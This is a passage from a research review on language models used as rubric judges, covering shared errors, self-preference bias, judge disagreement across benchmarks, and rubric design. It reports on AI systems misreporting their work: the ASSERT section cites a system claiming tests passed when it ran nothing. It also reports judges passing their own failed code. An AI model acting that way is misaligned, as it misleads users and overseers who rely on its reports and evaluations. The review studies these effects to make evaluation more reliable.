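Kohli's tasks are very different from open-ended chat, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also found shared errors when judges used rubrics. It compared three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with Jev, a model that returns only a probability for each permitted answer. The test used seven sets of answers that people had rated, mostly on ordered scales. On Jev's 84 most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts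 (96%), compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent. A panel that took the median verdict never did significantly better than its most accurate member.

Some of those errors may not be real errors, since the human raters disagreed with each other on 62 of the 72 that came from sets with several raters. The excess also appears to be smaller on yes/no criteria. On HealthBench, the language models repeated 44% of the most confident errors made by Perplexity's Decider, a second model of Jev's type, against an expected 25%.

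These figures all describe errors on single items, but a ranking depends on which models' answers the errors favour. If one judge in a panel of three gives its own model a 3-point bonus and the other two don't, averaging the scores cuts the bonus to 1 point, so pooling does protect against one judge's favouritism. If the other two also overrate that model by 3 points, the average keeps the whole bonus.

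## Experiments on whether judges still differ over yes/no criteria

If yes/no criteria stopped judges from favouring particular candidates, a panel of judges would have no favouritism to average out. Prosa's three judges produced identical rankings, which suggests that yes/no criteria can have this effect. Two other studies from 2026 tested more directly whether yes/no verdicts depend on the judge, and both found that they do. Earlier work had found that checklists make judges agree more often, which is compatible with those results.

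### More agreement on single verdicts

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared yes/no checklists with scores from 1 to 5. The twelve judges were nine openly available models, with 7 to 123 billion parameters, and three versions of GPT-4. They graded summaries and conversational replies on four qualities each, such as coherence and fluency. The checklist replaced each score with about 25 questions, such as whether every word is spelled correctly. The table shows agreement, measured with a version of kappa for several graders.

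| Judges | Summaries, 1–5 scores | Summaries, checklist | Replies, 1–5 scores | Replies, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Large open models | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Small open models | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 models | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The checklist raised agreement in every group, but the gain ranged from 0.51 for large models grading summaries to 0.01 for small models grading replies. A checklist doesn't help much if the judge can't answer its questions. The comparison favours the checklist somewhat, because kappa counts scores of 4 and 5 as a complete disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha shows larger gains, from 0.09 to 0.48 for summaries and from 0.06 to 0.45 for replies. But for large models scoring replies from 1 to 5, alpha was 0.01 and kappa was 0.51. That gap is hard to explain, so the kappa gains are safer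 to rely on.

Lee and colleagues measured agreement between judges on single texts and didn't rank the models that wrote them. *OpenBioRQ* compared rankings and also found more agreement with a fixed checklist, although its judges could give half marks. Neither result rules out favouritism, because a kappa of 0.67 leaves many disputed verdicts, which could all favour the same candidate.

### False passes on a judge's own failures

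To test whether judges favour their own answers on yes/no criteria, researchers need to know the correct verdicts. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) gets them from two benchmarks that a program can grade. Twelve models served as both judges and candidates: three sizes of Gemma 3, three of Qwen 3, two Llama 4 models, GPT-5, GPT-oss-120B, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

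The measure counts only criteria that a candidate really failed:

false-pass rate = failed criteria that the judge passed / all criteria that the candidate failed

self-preference ratio = judge's false-pass rate for itself / its average false-pass rate for other developers' models

A judge that is equally lenient with all models has a ratio of 1. The denominator excludes other models from the judge's own developer, since the judge may favour those too.

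The first benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts with instructions such as a ban on commas. Eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only those for Gemma 3 27B (1.08) and Qwen 3 235B (1.30) were significantly so. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 has a wide confidence interval, from 0.48 to 2.53, because GPT-5 failed only 32 criteria as a candidate and passed 7 of those failures as a judge. Gemma 3 4B passed 96% of the failures by other developers' models, so its ratio of 1.03 was close to the highest it could have been, 1/0.96, or 1.04.

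The second benchmark, LiveCodeBench, consists of programming problems. Pombal and colleagues turned 5,685 hidden tests for 177 problems into criteria, and the judges decided whether each program would pass each test. Self-preference was much clearer than on the first benchmark. The last column of the table, calculated from the published counts, estimates how many points out of 100 a judge adds to its own score by marking its own failed tests as passed more often than those of other developers' models.

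| Judge | False-pass rate, own code (%) | False-pass rate, other developers' code (%) | Ratio | Points added to own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0 | 1.9 | 20.15 | 2.1 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9 | 3.3 | 5.97 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 28.8 | 13.0 | 2.21 | 5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7 | 16.6 | 1.78 | 2.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8 | 57.9 | 1.34 | 7.3 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3 | 7.6 | 0.83 | −0.2 |

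GPT-5's ratio of 20 is so high partly because it hardly ever passed other developers' faulty code. Its own code failed only 337 tests, so wrongly passing 128 of them raised its score by only about 2 points more than even-handed judging would have. Llama 4 Maverick had a lower ratio, but its code failed 2,095 tests, and its extra leniency toward its own code raised its score by about 7 points. The ratio of false passes is therefore a poor measure of how far a judge can move a ranking.

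A strong model's bugs may also be harder to spot than a weak one's. To check this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one rival at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. So difficulty probably explains part of the ratio of 20, but not all. This control is imperfect, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. A model that misreads a problem when writing code may also misread it the same way when judging that code. This repeated mistake would affect its score in the same way as a preference for its own work.

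Judges' recognition of their own code seems to play a part. Pombal and colleagues asked the nine openly available judges whether they had written each program. The ratio was 1.88 for code that a judge correctly recognised as its own and 0.72 for code of its own that it didn't recognise. On IFEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 84% of criteria correctly at its default setting and about 92% with explicit reasoning settings, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6.

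### When a bonus changes the ranking

HealthBench is closer to ordinary chat but has no known correct verdicts, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five judges, one from each developer, as a reference. For each candidate, they took the difference between each judge's score and the reference score, then subtracted that judge's average difference over all twelve candidates. This removes the judge's overall leniency and leaves an estimate of the judge-candidate interaction.

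GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points higher than the reference did, and Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points higher. The other ten judges' scores for themselves ranged from 2.1 points below the reference to 2.6 points above it. The two Llama judges showed no self-preference by the false-pass ratio, at 0.71 and 0.80.

Llama 4 Scout gave itself 2.6 extra points, despite its ratio of 0.80. It also gave 3.2 extra points to Gemma 3 4B and 2.5 to Qwen 3 4B, both weaker candidates, and lowered the score of GPT-5, the strongest, by 5.2. A judge that misses many failures narrows the gap between weak and strong candidates in this way, because weak candidates have more failures to miss. The extra points Scout gave itself seem to be part of this general leniency towards weak models.

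Adding a judge's deviations to the reference scores gives roughly the ranking that judge would have produced. The table shows the results for three judges, with leniency removed.

| Candidate | Reference | GPT-5 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | Gemma 3 4B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2 | 75.8 | 73.1 | 58.7 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 63.0 | 61.5 | 62.7 | 66.9 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.5 | 61.6 | 61.6 | 55.2 |
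| Gemma 3 27B | 58.6 | 56.0 | 58.5 | 64.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57.2 | 54.7 | 57.3 | 65.7 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 57.1 | 56.4 | 56.3 | 55.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8 | 55.8 | 55.3 | 46.9 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 51.7 | 49.4 | 47.8 | 52.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.0 | 50.9 | 50.6 | 45.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 47.7 | 45.6 | 46.2 | 58.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.0 | 42.5 | 41.4 | 40.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 39.2 | 39.9 | 39.2 | 40.8 |

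The extra points GPT-5 gave itself did not change first place, because it was already 8 points ahead. The same calculation puts GPT-5 first under eleven of the twelve judges. As judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 order three or four of the 66 candidate pairs differently, all in the middle of the table, where scores are close. With Gemma 3 4B as the judge, GPT-5 falls to fourth and Gemma 3 4B rises from tenth to fifth.

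This result partly supports Prosa's, using a benchmark with different candidates and criteria written by physicians. Capable judges mostly agree on the ranking when candidates' scores are far apart, but they still disagree on the order of candidates with similar scores, and a weak judge can produce a very different ranking. Without holistic scores for the same answers, however, we can't tell how much of the agreement comes from the yes/no criteria.

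The reference is a vote among models and can be wrong, so some of the extra passes GPT-5 gives itself may be correct. The vote may also hide some self-preference, because every judge's developer had a model in it. When Pombal and colleagues excluded models by the judge's developer from the vote, GPT-5's false-pass ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67, and GPT-oss-120B's rose from 1.00 to 1.26.

Judges were more likely to overrate their own answers on some kinds of criteria than on others. The odds of a false pass on a judge's own answer rose by an extra factor of about 2 for criteria about emergency referrals and 6.5 for criteria about communication, although the estimate for communication is very uncertain. The extra effect was only 8% for criteria that describe something an answer should avoid, and there was no clear extra effect for criteria about following instructions.

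Some pairs of judges show no self-preference with a rubric. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna gave its own answers 0.874 on average and Claude Sonnet 5's answers 0.886. Sonnet 5 gave the same two sets 0.861 and 0.864. Luna was the more lenient judge, but both judges scored Sonnet 5's answers higher, Luna by more. This is a single favourable case with one model from each developer, so it doesn't show that rubrics remove the bias in general.

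### The same criteria in four formats

Pombal and colleagues also ran something close to the experiment that would isolate decomposition. They gave the nine openly available judges the same IFEval criteria in four formats:

| Format | What the judge returned |
|---|---|
| One criterion per prompt | A yes or no |
| All criteria in one prompt | A yes or no for each |
| Overall fraction | One estimate of the share met, such as 2/3 |
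| Pairwise comparison | The answer that meets the criteria better, or a tie |

Self-preference was much worse in pairwise comparison than in the other formats, and it differed little between yes/no verdicts and a single overall fraction. This suggests that judges became fairer when they no longer had to choose between their own answer and another model's, and that splitting the grade into separate verdicts helped little.

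Prosa never used pairwise comparison, so if this result applies to Prosa, the shared list of criteria may have done more to align its judges than the yes/no format did. The result may not apply, for two reasons. With one criterion per prompt, these judges' ratios on IFEval were all between 1.03 and 1.30, so there was little self-preference for any format to remove. A judge that has to report the fraction of criteria met may also check them one by one before answering, which would effectively make the overall fraction a yes/no checklist.

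Putting one criterion in each prompt led to slightly more self-preference than putting all the criteria in one prompt. A halo effect should have produced the opposite. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a narrow question may make it easier for a judge to explain away its own failure.

Ansari and colleagues cited this work against rubric design, but it doesn't support so broad a conclusion. Although self-preference persisted with yes/no criteria, the pairwise comparison shows that the format can greatly affect its size.

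### Voting and dropping disputed criteria

Pombal and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first was a majority vote among five judges, the largest model from each developer. The table compares each judge's self-preference ratio on LiveCodeBench with the panel's ratio for the same model's code.

| Candidate | Ratio with itself as judge | Ratio with the panel as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
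| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The vote significantly reduced the ratio for every candidate except Qwen 3 235B. But the panel still passed GPT-5's failures about four times as often as those of other developers' models. GPT-5 had only one vote in five, so most of these false passes needed at least two votes from judges with no obvious reason to favour it. The most likely explanation is that GPT-5's bugs are harder to find, which would also explain part of the original ratio of 20. The ratios well below 1 for Llama and Gemma fit this explanation, since their bugs were easier to spot.

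On IFEval, the vote lowered GPT-5's ratio from 1.47 to 1.10 and Qwen 3 235B's from 1.30 to 1.19, but none of the changes was significant. On criteria that all twelve candidates had failed, the five judges agreed more than chance would predict, with an alpha of 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench. Every pass on those criteria is wrong, so this agreement must mean the judges tended to miss the same failures.

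The second remedy was to drop IFEval criteria on which judges often disagreed. Average self-preference fell as the required level of agreement rose. Prosa's filters don't target disputed criteria, so this result doesn't explain its identical ranks.

### Three models judging one another for deception

Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) found a much larger judge effect in *ASSERT*. ASSERT is Microsoft software for auditing how AI systems behave, and the team tried it on deception in conversation. They defined deception as misleading a user about something that matters, whether or not the system meant to. For example, a system might say it ran some code and the tests passed, when the transcript shows that it ran nothing.

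The audit covered GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3. Each system had 120 conversations of up to six turns with a simulated user, who relied on the system's answers, stated something false, challenged it over a contradiction or asked for an official account. The same three models judged every transcript. The rubric had ten criteria. Six covered behaviour that should never appear, such as inventing a source, and four covered behaviour that some situations require, such as admitting uncertainty. Each judge first decided which criteria applied, then gave a yes/no verdict on each of those. A transcript counted as compliant only if it met every criterion that applied.

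| Judge | Rate for GPT-5.5 | Rate for Opus 4.7 | Rate for Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok 4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

The three judges produced three different rankings. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each ranked itself first and the other second. Grok 4.3 ranked Opus 4.7 first and itself second.

The additive model predicts the rate each judge would give each candidate if there were no judge-candidate interaction. The nine rates average 81.2%. GPT-5.5 receives 85.7% on average as a candidate and gives 65.3% on average as a judge, so the model predicts that it would give itself 85.7 + 65.3 − 81.2 = 69.8%. It actually gave itself 82%, about 12 points more. By the same calculation, Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 each gave themselves about 10 points more than predicted.

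| Judge | Extra points for GPT-5.5 | Extra points for Opus 4.7 | Extra points for Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +12.2 | −6.8 | −5.4 |
| Opus 4.7 | −5.8 | +10.2 | −4.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | −6.4 | −3.4 | +9.9 |

Every judge seems to favour itself, but Grok 4.3's bonus is misleading because it flagged only 11 of 360 transcripts, so its pass rates are all close to 100%. The other two judges rated Grok 4.3 well below the other systems, and any judge that passes nearly everything will appear to favour the weakest system. If Grok 4.3 had given all three systems 97%, its bonus to itself would still have been 9.9 points. The order of its three scores also means little, because it flagged only six transcripts from GPT-5.5, four from itself and one from Opus 4.7.

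The disagreement between the other two judges, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, is hard to explain by chance. GPT-5.5 put itself 18 points ahead of Opus 4.7 (standard error about 6), and Opus 4.7 put itself 17 points ahead of GPT-5.5 (standard error about 4). Of Opus 4.7's 120 transcripts, GPT-5.5 flagged 43 and Opus 4.7 flagged 4. When Fogliato and colleagues had GPT-5.5 grade its own transcripts five more times, the share it left unflagged stayed between 81% and 83%.

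Opus 4.7 may grade its own transcripts too leniently, or GPT-5.5 may grade them too harshly. The table doesn't show which, and no human labels were available to settle it. Either way, someone choosing between the two systems faces the same problem.

### Whether the ten criteria helped

Fogliato and colleagues also tested whether judges would agree more without separate criteria. They gave the judges the same written definition of deception but asked for one verdict on each whole transcript. They tested only GPT-5.5's transcripts this way.

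| Result on GPT-5.5's 120 transcripts | Ten criteria | One verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance according to GPT-5.5 | 82% | 84% |
| Compliance according to Opus 4.7 | 80% | 84% |
| Compliance according to Grok 4.3 | 95% | 99% |
| Transcripts on which GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 disagreed | 26 | 20 |

GPT-5.5's and Opus 4.7's rates were 15 points apart whether they gave a single verdict or used the yes/no criteria. They disagreed about slightly more transcripts with the criteria, although the difference is small enough to be chance. Fifteen transcripts were disputed under both methods. Splitting a definition the judges already shared into ten yes/no criteria therefore brought them no closer together. The test covered only one system, so it can't show whether the reversal between the two judges would have been larger, smaller or absent with a single verdict.

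Judges with nearly equal rates also often disagreed about which transcripts to flag. With the ten criteria, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 flagged GPT-5.5's transcripts at almost the same rate, but both flagged only 10 of the 36 transcripts that at least one of them flagged (kappa of about 0.30). Opus 4.7 more often flagged mild concessions under pressure from the user, and GPT-5.5 more often flagged literal factual errors. When both flagged a transcript, they usually named similar violations. They mostly disagreed about how much evidence a violation requires.

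A further test confirmed that the compliance rate depends on how much evidence the judge needs before flagging a violation. The team changed only that requirement, keeping the same GPT-5.5 judge, transcripts and criteria definitions, and the rate rose from about 80% with a loose standard of evidence to over 90% with a strict one.

### Why Prosa's judges agreed

The wide spread of Prosa's candidates explains only part of the contrast with Malaquias Junior and colleagues. A bonus of 4.6 points, like the one GPT-5 gave itself on HealthBench, would probably have moved each of Prosa's three judges past a neighbour in the ranking, so their biases must have been smaller. This isn't surprising, because only two of the twelve HealthBench judges gave themselves more than 3 extra points. Prosa may have used three of the less biased judges, and a different three might not have agreed on every rank.

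ASSERT has 120 pass/fail results per system, compared with Prosa's 8,408 verdicts per candidate. ASSERT's 120 results are too few to support Grok 4.3's ranking of the systems, but the disagreement between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 is much too large to be explained by sampling error.

The aggregation rules also differ. Prosa counts the share of criteria that a candidate passes, while ASSERT fails a transcript for a single violation. If a judge wrongly fails each criterion with probability α, and its errors are independent, it wrongly fails a transcript with k criteria with probability

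1 − (1 − α)^k.

Suppose one judge wrongly fails 2% of criteria and another 0.2%. Under Prosa's rule, their scores for a faultless candidate differ by 1.8 points. Under ASSERT's rule, with ten criteria, the first judge fails 18% of faultless transcripts and the second fails 2%, a difference of 16 points. Fogliato and colleagues point out that a longer rubric can therefore lower the reported pass rate even if the system's behaviour doesn't change.

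The rule also enlarges real differences between systems in much the same way, so it is unlikely to reverse a ranking on its own. But it counts one doubtful slip the same as ten serious violations, and ASSERT's judges disagreed mainly about which transcripts contained any violation. Under Prosa's rule, a candidate loses only one verdict out of thousands for a doubtful slip.

The most important difference is probably what the judges had to decide. Prosa's criteria were meant to state the facts to look for. Deciding whether an omission is misleading, or whether a system gave in too easily to a user, takes much more judgement. ASSERT's results vary with the topic. In an audit of whether systems infer sensitive facts about people, changing the judge moved the overall rate by no more than about 6 points.

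A criterion can also be objective but hard to check. A program either passes a test or fails it, but a judge that only reads the code can easily get the answer wrong. On LiveCodeBench, most judges were wrong more often in their own favour. Yes/no criteria seem to limit favouritism best when the answer to each question is plain from the text.

Researchers could use Fogliato and colleagues' existing verdicts to test part of this explanation. They could rescore the 360 transcripts by the share of applicable criteria met, as Prosa does. If GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each still came first under its own judgement, the all-or-nothing rule would not be the cause. Asking all three judges for a single verdict on the other 240 transcripts would then show whether the ten criteria had reduced or increased the reversal.

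## What working benchmarks found when they changed the judge

Developers who only want to rank models sometimes also try a second or third judge and publish the comparison to show that their leaderboard holds up. Several did so in 2026, mostly on tasks more specialised than everyday chat.

Two of these benchmarks use numerical scores. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 178 requests that users had sent to a commercial research agent for scientists. Judges opened the files each model produced and gave its work an overall score from 0 to 10. *EcomWriteBench* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) had judges score texts for online shops from 0 to 10 on separate abilities, such as fluency and empathy.

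Other papers use grading criteria. In *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), models read ten to twelve documents about an invented military crisis and wrote a planning brief. Judges graded the briefs against 1,257 pass/fail requirements covering ten crises. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) has 820 reasoning problems, 528 of which have criteria, typically six each. Judges can give partial credit, so these criteria aren't strictly yes/no. On the other 292 problems, judges check only the final answer. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents open-source grading software. In one test, two judges applied 931 yes/no criteria to reports from three AI systems that search the literature and write up what they find.

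*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) also compared evaluators, but used people instead of judge models. Two business experts graded each of six models' answers to 413 questions about management decisions in Europe.

| Benchmark | Format | Judges | Candidates | Rank agreement | Agreement on single scores or verdicts | Largest difference in leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-Bench, Brueckner and colleagues | Overall score, 0–10 | 3 | 9 | Spearman 0.90 to 1.00 | 63% to 91% within a point | 1.0 out of 10 |
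| EcomWriteBench, Liang and colleagues | Score per ability, 0–10 | 3 | 7 | Spearman 0.82 to 0.93, Kendall 0.62 to 0.81 | 82% to 87% within a point | Not given |
| GIM, Patel and colleagues | Criteria with partial credit, or final answer | 5 | 53 | Spearman 0.996 on average | Kappa 0.82 | 8.2 out of 100 |
| MA-Bench, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | Pass/fail criteria | 3 | 10 | Spearman 0.89 to 0.94 | 80% to 85%, kappa 0.61 to 0.70 | 9.3 out of 100 |
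| Autorubric, Rao and Callison-Burch | Yes/no criteria | 2 | 3 | Same order | 78.5%, kappa 0.53 | 10.3 out of 100 |
| EuroExec, Arnal and colleagues | Checklist, and scores from 1 to 5 | 2 experts per answer | 6 | Kendall 0.43 with checklists, 0.35 with scores | Not given | Not given |

The rank correlations for K-Bench and the leniency figures for MA-Bench and Autorubric are calculated from the published scores. Brueckner and colleagues themselves report a Kendall's W of 0.955. Kendall's W measures agreement among two or more rankings and is 1 when they are identical.

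### Similar order, different level

In all four benchmarks that reported judge leniency, the strictest and most lenient judges were 8 to 10 points apart on a 100-point scale. The gap was about the same in K-Bench, where judges gave one overall score, as in MA-Bench, where they gave pass/fail verdicts, so pass/fail criteria evidently don't make judges equally strict.

A judge that is equally strict with every model doesn't change the ranking, but it can change which models reach a pass mark. On K-Bench's scale, an 8 means that a scientist would accept the work with minor edits. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reached an average of 8 when Qwen3.8-Max or Grok 4.5 was the judge, but no model did when GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge. GPT-5.6 Sol rated 22% of the results fully successful, compared with 49% for Qwen3.8-Max.

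Patel and colleagues estimate each judge's leniency and subtract it, so someone who can afford only one of GIM's five judges can still put a new model on the same scale as the other models. The correction is useful when different judges have graded different models, but it can't change the order of models that one judge has graded on the same problems. It may also remove differences in the judges' stated confidence as well as their strictness, because GIM multiplies each score by that confidence. A judge that passes a criterion with 90% confidence awards only 0.9.

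GIM has the highest rank agreement in the table, but its judges still disagreed about first place. The 53 candidates are mostly models at different reasoning settings, plus groups of people working with AI. When the five judges ranked them separately, two put GPT-5.4 Pro at its highest reasoning setting first, one chose the same model at the next setting down, and two chose a group of 15 people working with AI. Further down, judges differed by up to five places on some candidates, although no judge put a published candidate more than three places from its position in the combined ranking.

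### Offsets that vary by candidate

Brueckner and colleagues summarise their result as agreement on order and disagreement on level. GPT-5.6 Sol was much stricter with some models than with others, though. Compared with the average of the other two judges, it took 1.8 points off Claude Opus 5, 1.5 off Kimi K3 and 1.2 off Grok 4.5. It took only 0.4 off GPT-5.6 Luna, from its own developer, and 0.2 off itself. (It also took little off the weakest models, but they were already near the bottom of the scale.)

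The other two judges produced identical rankings, with Claude Opus 5 first, GPT-5.6 Sol second, Kimi K3 third and GPT-5.6 Luna fourth. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked itself first, Luna second and Opus third. Its scores for Opus were so low that it also came first in the three-judge average, by 8.04 to 7.61. Brueckner and colleagues treat first place as unresolved and advise readers to prefer the rankings of judges that are not also candidates. No one would have noticed the problem from the Kendall's W of 0.955, which indicates strong agreement between rankings.

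Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say that their two alternative judges are more lenient than GPT-5.6, the main judge, by "a roughly constant offset". On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored candidates 3.9 points higher and Claude Opus 5 scored them 9.3 points higher. But Gemini's offset ranged from 1.0 point for GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.9 for Qwen3.8-Max, while neighbouring candidates in the ranking were only about 2.5 points apart on average. With Gemini as the judge, Qwen3.8-Max therefore rose two places, GPT-5.6 Sol fell two, and GPT-6 Astra replaced Claude Opus 5 at the top.

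Those figures come from the ten candidates that all three judges graded. GPT-5.6 and Gemini also graded a larger set of twenty. Both ranked Muse Spark 1.3 first, and no candidate moved more than four places between the two judges. Because the benchmark has only ten crises, each candidate's score is uncertain by about 8 points either way, so many candidates with adjacent ranks were not reliably separated under any judge.

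MA-Bench found little sign that judges favour their own model family. It took the difference between two judges' scores for one judge's own family, then subtracted the difference between their scores for all other models. The largest preference for a judge's own family was half a point out of 100, and several judges were slightly harder on their own family. A GPT-5.6 judge showed almost no family preference with pass/fail criteria, while on K-Bench, which used overall scores, another GPT-5.6 judge clearly favoured itself and Luna. This fits the idea that criteria reduce favouritism, but the tasks were very different, and MA-Bench doesn't specify which version of GPT-5.6 was the judge.

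In Autorubric's test, the two judges ranked the three systems in the same order. This is weak evidence of agreement, because two random rankings of three systems match one time in six. The gaps between the systems also changed considerably with the judge.

| System | Score from Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Score from Gemini 3 Flash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 69.2 | 81.0 | 11.8 |
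| OpenAI DeepResearch | 62.0 | 77.1 | 15.1 |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 57.9 | 61.8 | 3.9 |

OpenAI's system led Grok's by 4 points with Sonnet as the judge and by 15 with Gemini. The lead of Google's system over OpenAI's was statistically significant with Sonnet (p = 0.003) but not with Gemini (p = 0.22). In an earlier test by the researchers who created these questions, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, OpenAI's system came out ahead by 70.3 to 69.3.

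Most of the disputed verdicts in this test went the same way. Treat the scores as pass rates, which is approximate because important criteria count for more. The judges disagreed on 21.5% of verdicts, and Gemini passed about 10.3 percentage points more. If x is the percentage that only Gemini passed and y the percentage that only Sonnet passed, then

x + y = 21.5 and x − y = 10.3, so x = 15.9 and y = 5.6.

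Gemini was therefore the more lenient judge in about three quarters of the disagreements. Those extra passes mattered for the ranking because Grok's system received far fewer of them than the other two systems did.

### Why the table cannot rank the formats

K-Bench's overall scores produced about as much rank agreement as MA-Bench's pass/fail criteria, and the holistic judges in Prosa agreed more closely than either, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.986. Rank agreement also depends on how far apart the candidates are, as it did in Prosa. The table therefore doesn't show that GIM's format is the best or EcomWriteBench's the worst.

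Recalculating the correlation for candidates that are close together reveals the effect. In each row below, the judges, answers and format stay the same. The figures are averages over all pairs of judges, calculated from the published scores and ranks, except for GIM's 0.996.

| Benchmark | All candidates | A closer group | Which group |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-Bench | 0.94 | 0.61 | The top five of nine |
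| MA-Bench | 0.92 | 0.75 | The top six of ten |
| GIM | 0.996 | 0.66 | The eight in places 27 to 34 |

All three of K-Bench's judges ranked the bottom four models in the same order. GIM's candidates range from Llama 3.3 70B without reasoning to GPT-5.4 Pro, but the eight in the last row fall within 0.17 units of one another on its ability scale, which runs from about −1.7 to 1.7. On EcomWriteBench's full leaderboard, 14 of the 15 entries score between 8.9 and 9.6 out of 10. Its lower correlations may reflect this crowding more than its use of 0-to-10 scores. Seven candidates form only 21 pairs, so a Kendall correlation of 0.62 means the judges ordered four of them differently.

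Arnal and colleagues calculated EuroExec's low correlations by comparing how two experts ranked the six answers to a single question. The other benchmarks average each candidate's results over many tasks before ranking, which lets random differences cancel, so EuroExec's figures don't show that experts agree less than language models do. They do allow a fair comparison between checklists and scores from 1 to 5, because the same experts graded the same answers both ways. Ignoring ties, the correlation of 0.43 for checklists means that two experts put about 29% of answer pairs in opposite orders, and the correlation of 0.35 for scores means about 33%. Checklists helped a little, as they had for the experts in Qin and colleagues' study.

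How stable a leaderboard looks also depends on which check its authors publish. Liang and colleagues report Spearman correlations of 0.82 to 0.93 between judges on seven candidates, and 0.94 to 0.99 between each judge and the combined ranking of all 15 entries. Correlations with the combined ranking tend to be higher because each judge supplies part of the combined score, and a program grades some abilities identically whichever judge is used.

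Published checks probably lean towards stable rankings, because teams have less reason to report a ranking that changed sharply under a second judge. Teams can also improve agreement between judges before they measure it. Patel and colleagues tried their criteria on several judges and rewrote those that repeatedly drew low confidence. That is sensible test design, but the resulting agreement is weaker evidence about criteria that nobody has revised.

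### What judges disagree about

Judges generally agreed more when they could look for something specific. On EcomWriteBench, their scores were 1.78 points apart on subjective abilities and 0.96 apart on objective ones. In Autorubric's test, the judges disagreed on 28% of verdicts about critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those about depth or about listing the required items. GIM's judges agreed most on quantitative problems, with a kappa of 0.87.

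They agreed least on GIM's problems about constraints, with a kappa of 0.68. Patel and colleagues call this category subjective, but one of its problems requires five explanations of exactly 100 words each. A word count is objective but hard to check by reading, as was the faulty code in Pombal and colleagues' test.

K-Bench's judges disagreed most on scientific accuracy, where their scores differed by 1.47 points on average, followed by honesty at 1.32. They differed by only 0.59 on communication. A judge can assess a report's clarity from the text alone, but needs knowledge of the subject to tell whether a statistical method suits the data.

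Judges can give very different scores and still put results in a similar order. K-Bench's judges had an average Spearman correlation of 0.76 in how they ordered individual results, both on scientific accuracy and on communication. The correlation was lowest for honesty, at 0.69, and highest for the quality of the files produced, at 0.86. A leaderboard that gave more weight to honesty would probably depend more on its judge.

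On GIM, judges also disagreed most on problems where a model's own results varied between attempts. The score on a single problem typically varied slightly less between judges (0.080 on a scale from 0 to 1) than between repeated attempts by the same model graded by the same judge (0.097).

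## Tests that change the rubric and keep the judge

Developers who check a leaderboard usually change the judge and keep the criteria. Keeping the judge and changing the criteria shows whether yes/no scoring makes a ranking independent of one model's idea of quality, or only replaces that idea with the criteria writer's. The most detailed test of this kind is *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, a Microsoft study from October 2026. Changing the criteria moved its pass rates by more than 90 points, while changing the judge usually moved them by only a few.

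### Security reports with planted flaws

The study's task imitates an AI agent inspecting a company's cloud account and reporting its security weaknesses. The researchers invented 12 accounts, each with an inventory containing two planted weaknesses and several minor points that a report may leave out. In one account, anyone on the internet can read a folder of payroll files, and the company keeps no log of who opens it. Each account had two correct reports (24 in total) and four flawed ones (48 in total). Each flawed report had a single flaw: a missed weakness, an invented one, a real one in the wrong place, or an exaggerated consequence.

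The judge read the inventory, a report and a standard for grading the report. If the standard was a list of criteria, the report had to meet all of them to pass. The researchers varied four factors.

| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Content | The judge's own idea of a correct report, a generic 1-to-5 scale, criteria written by hand, or criteria written by Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Number of criteria | 2, 4 or 6 hand-written; 4, 8 or 12 from Opus |
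| Presentation | A yes/no list, one paragraph to read as a whole, or a 1-to-5 score for each criterion |
| Judge | Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5 |

The next table shows how many correct reports the strictest and most lenient of the three judges passed.

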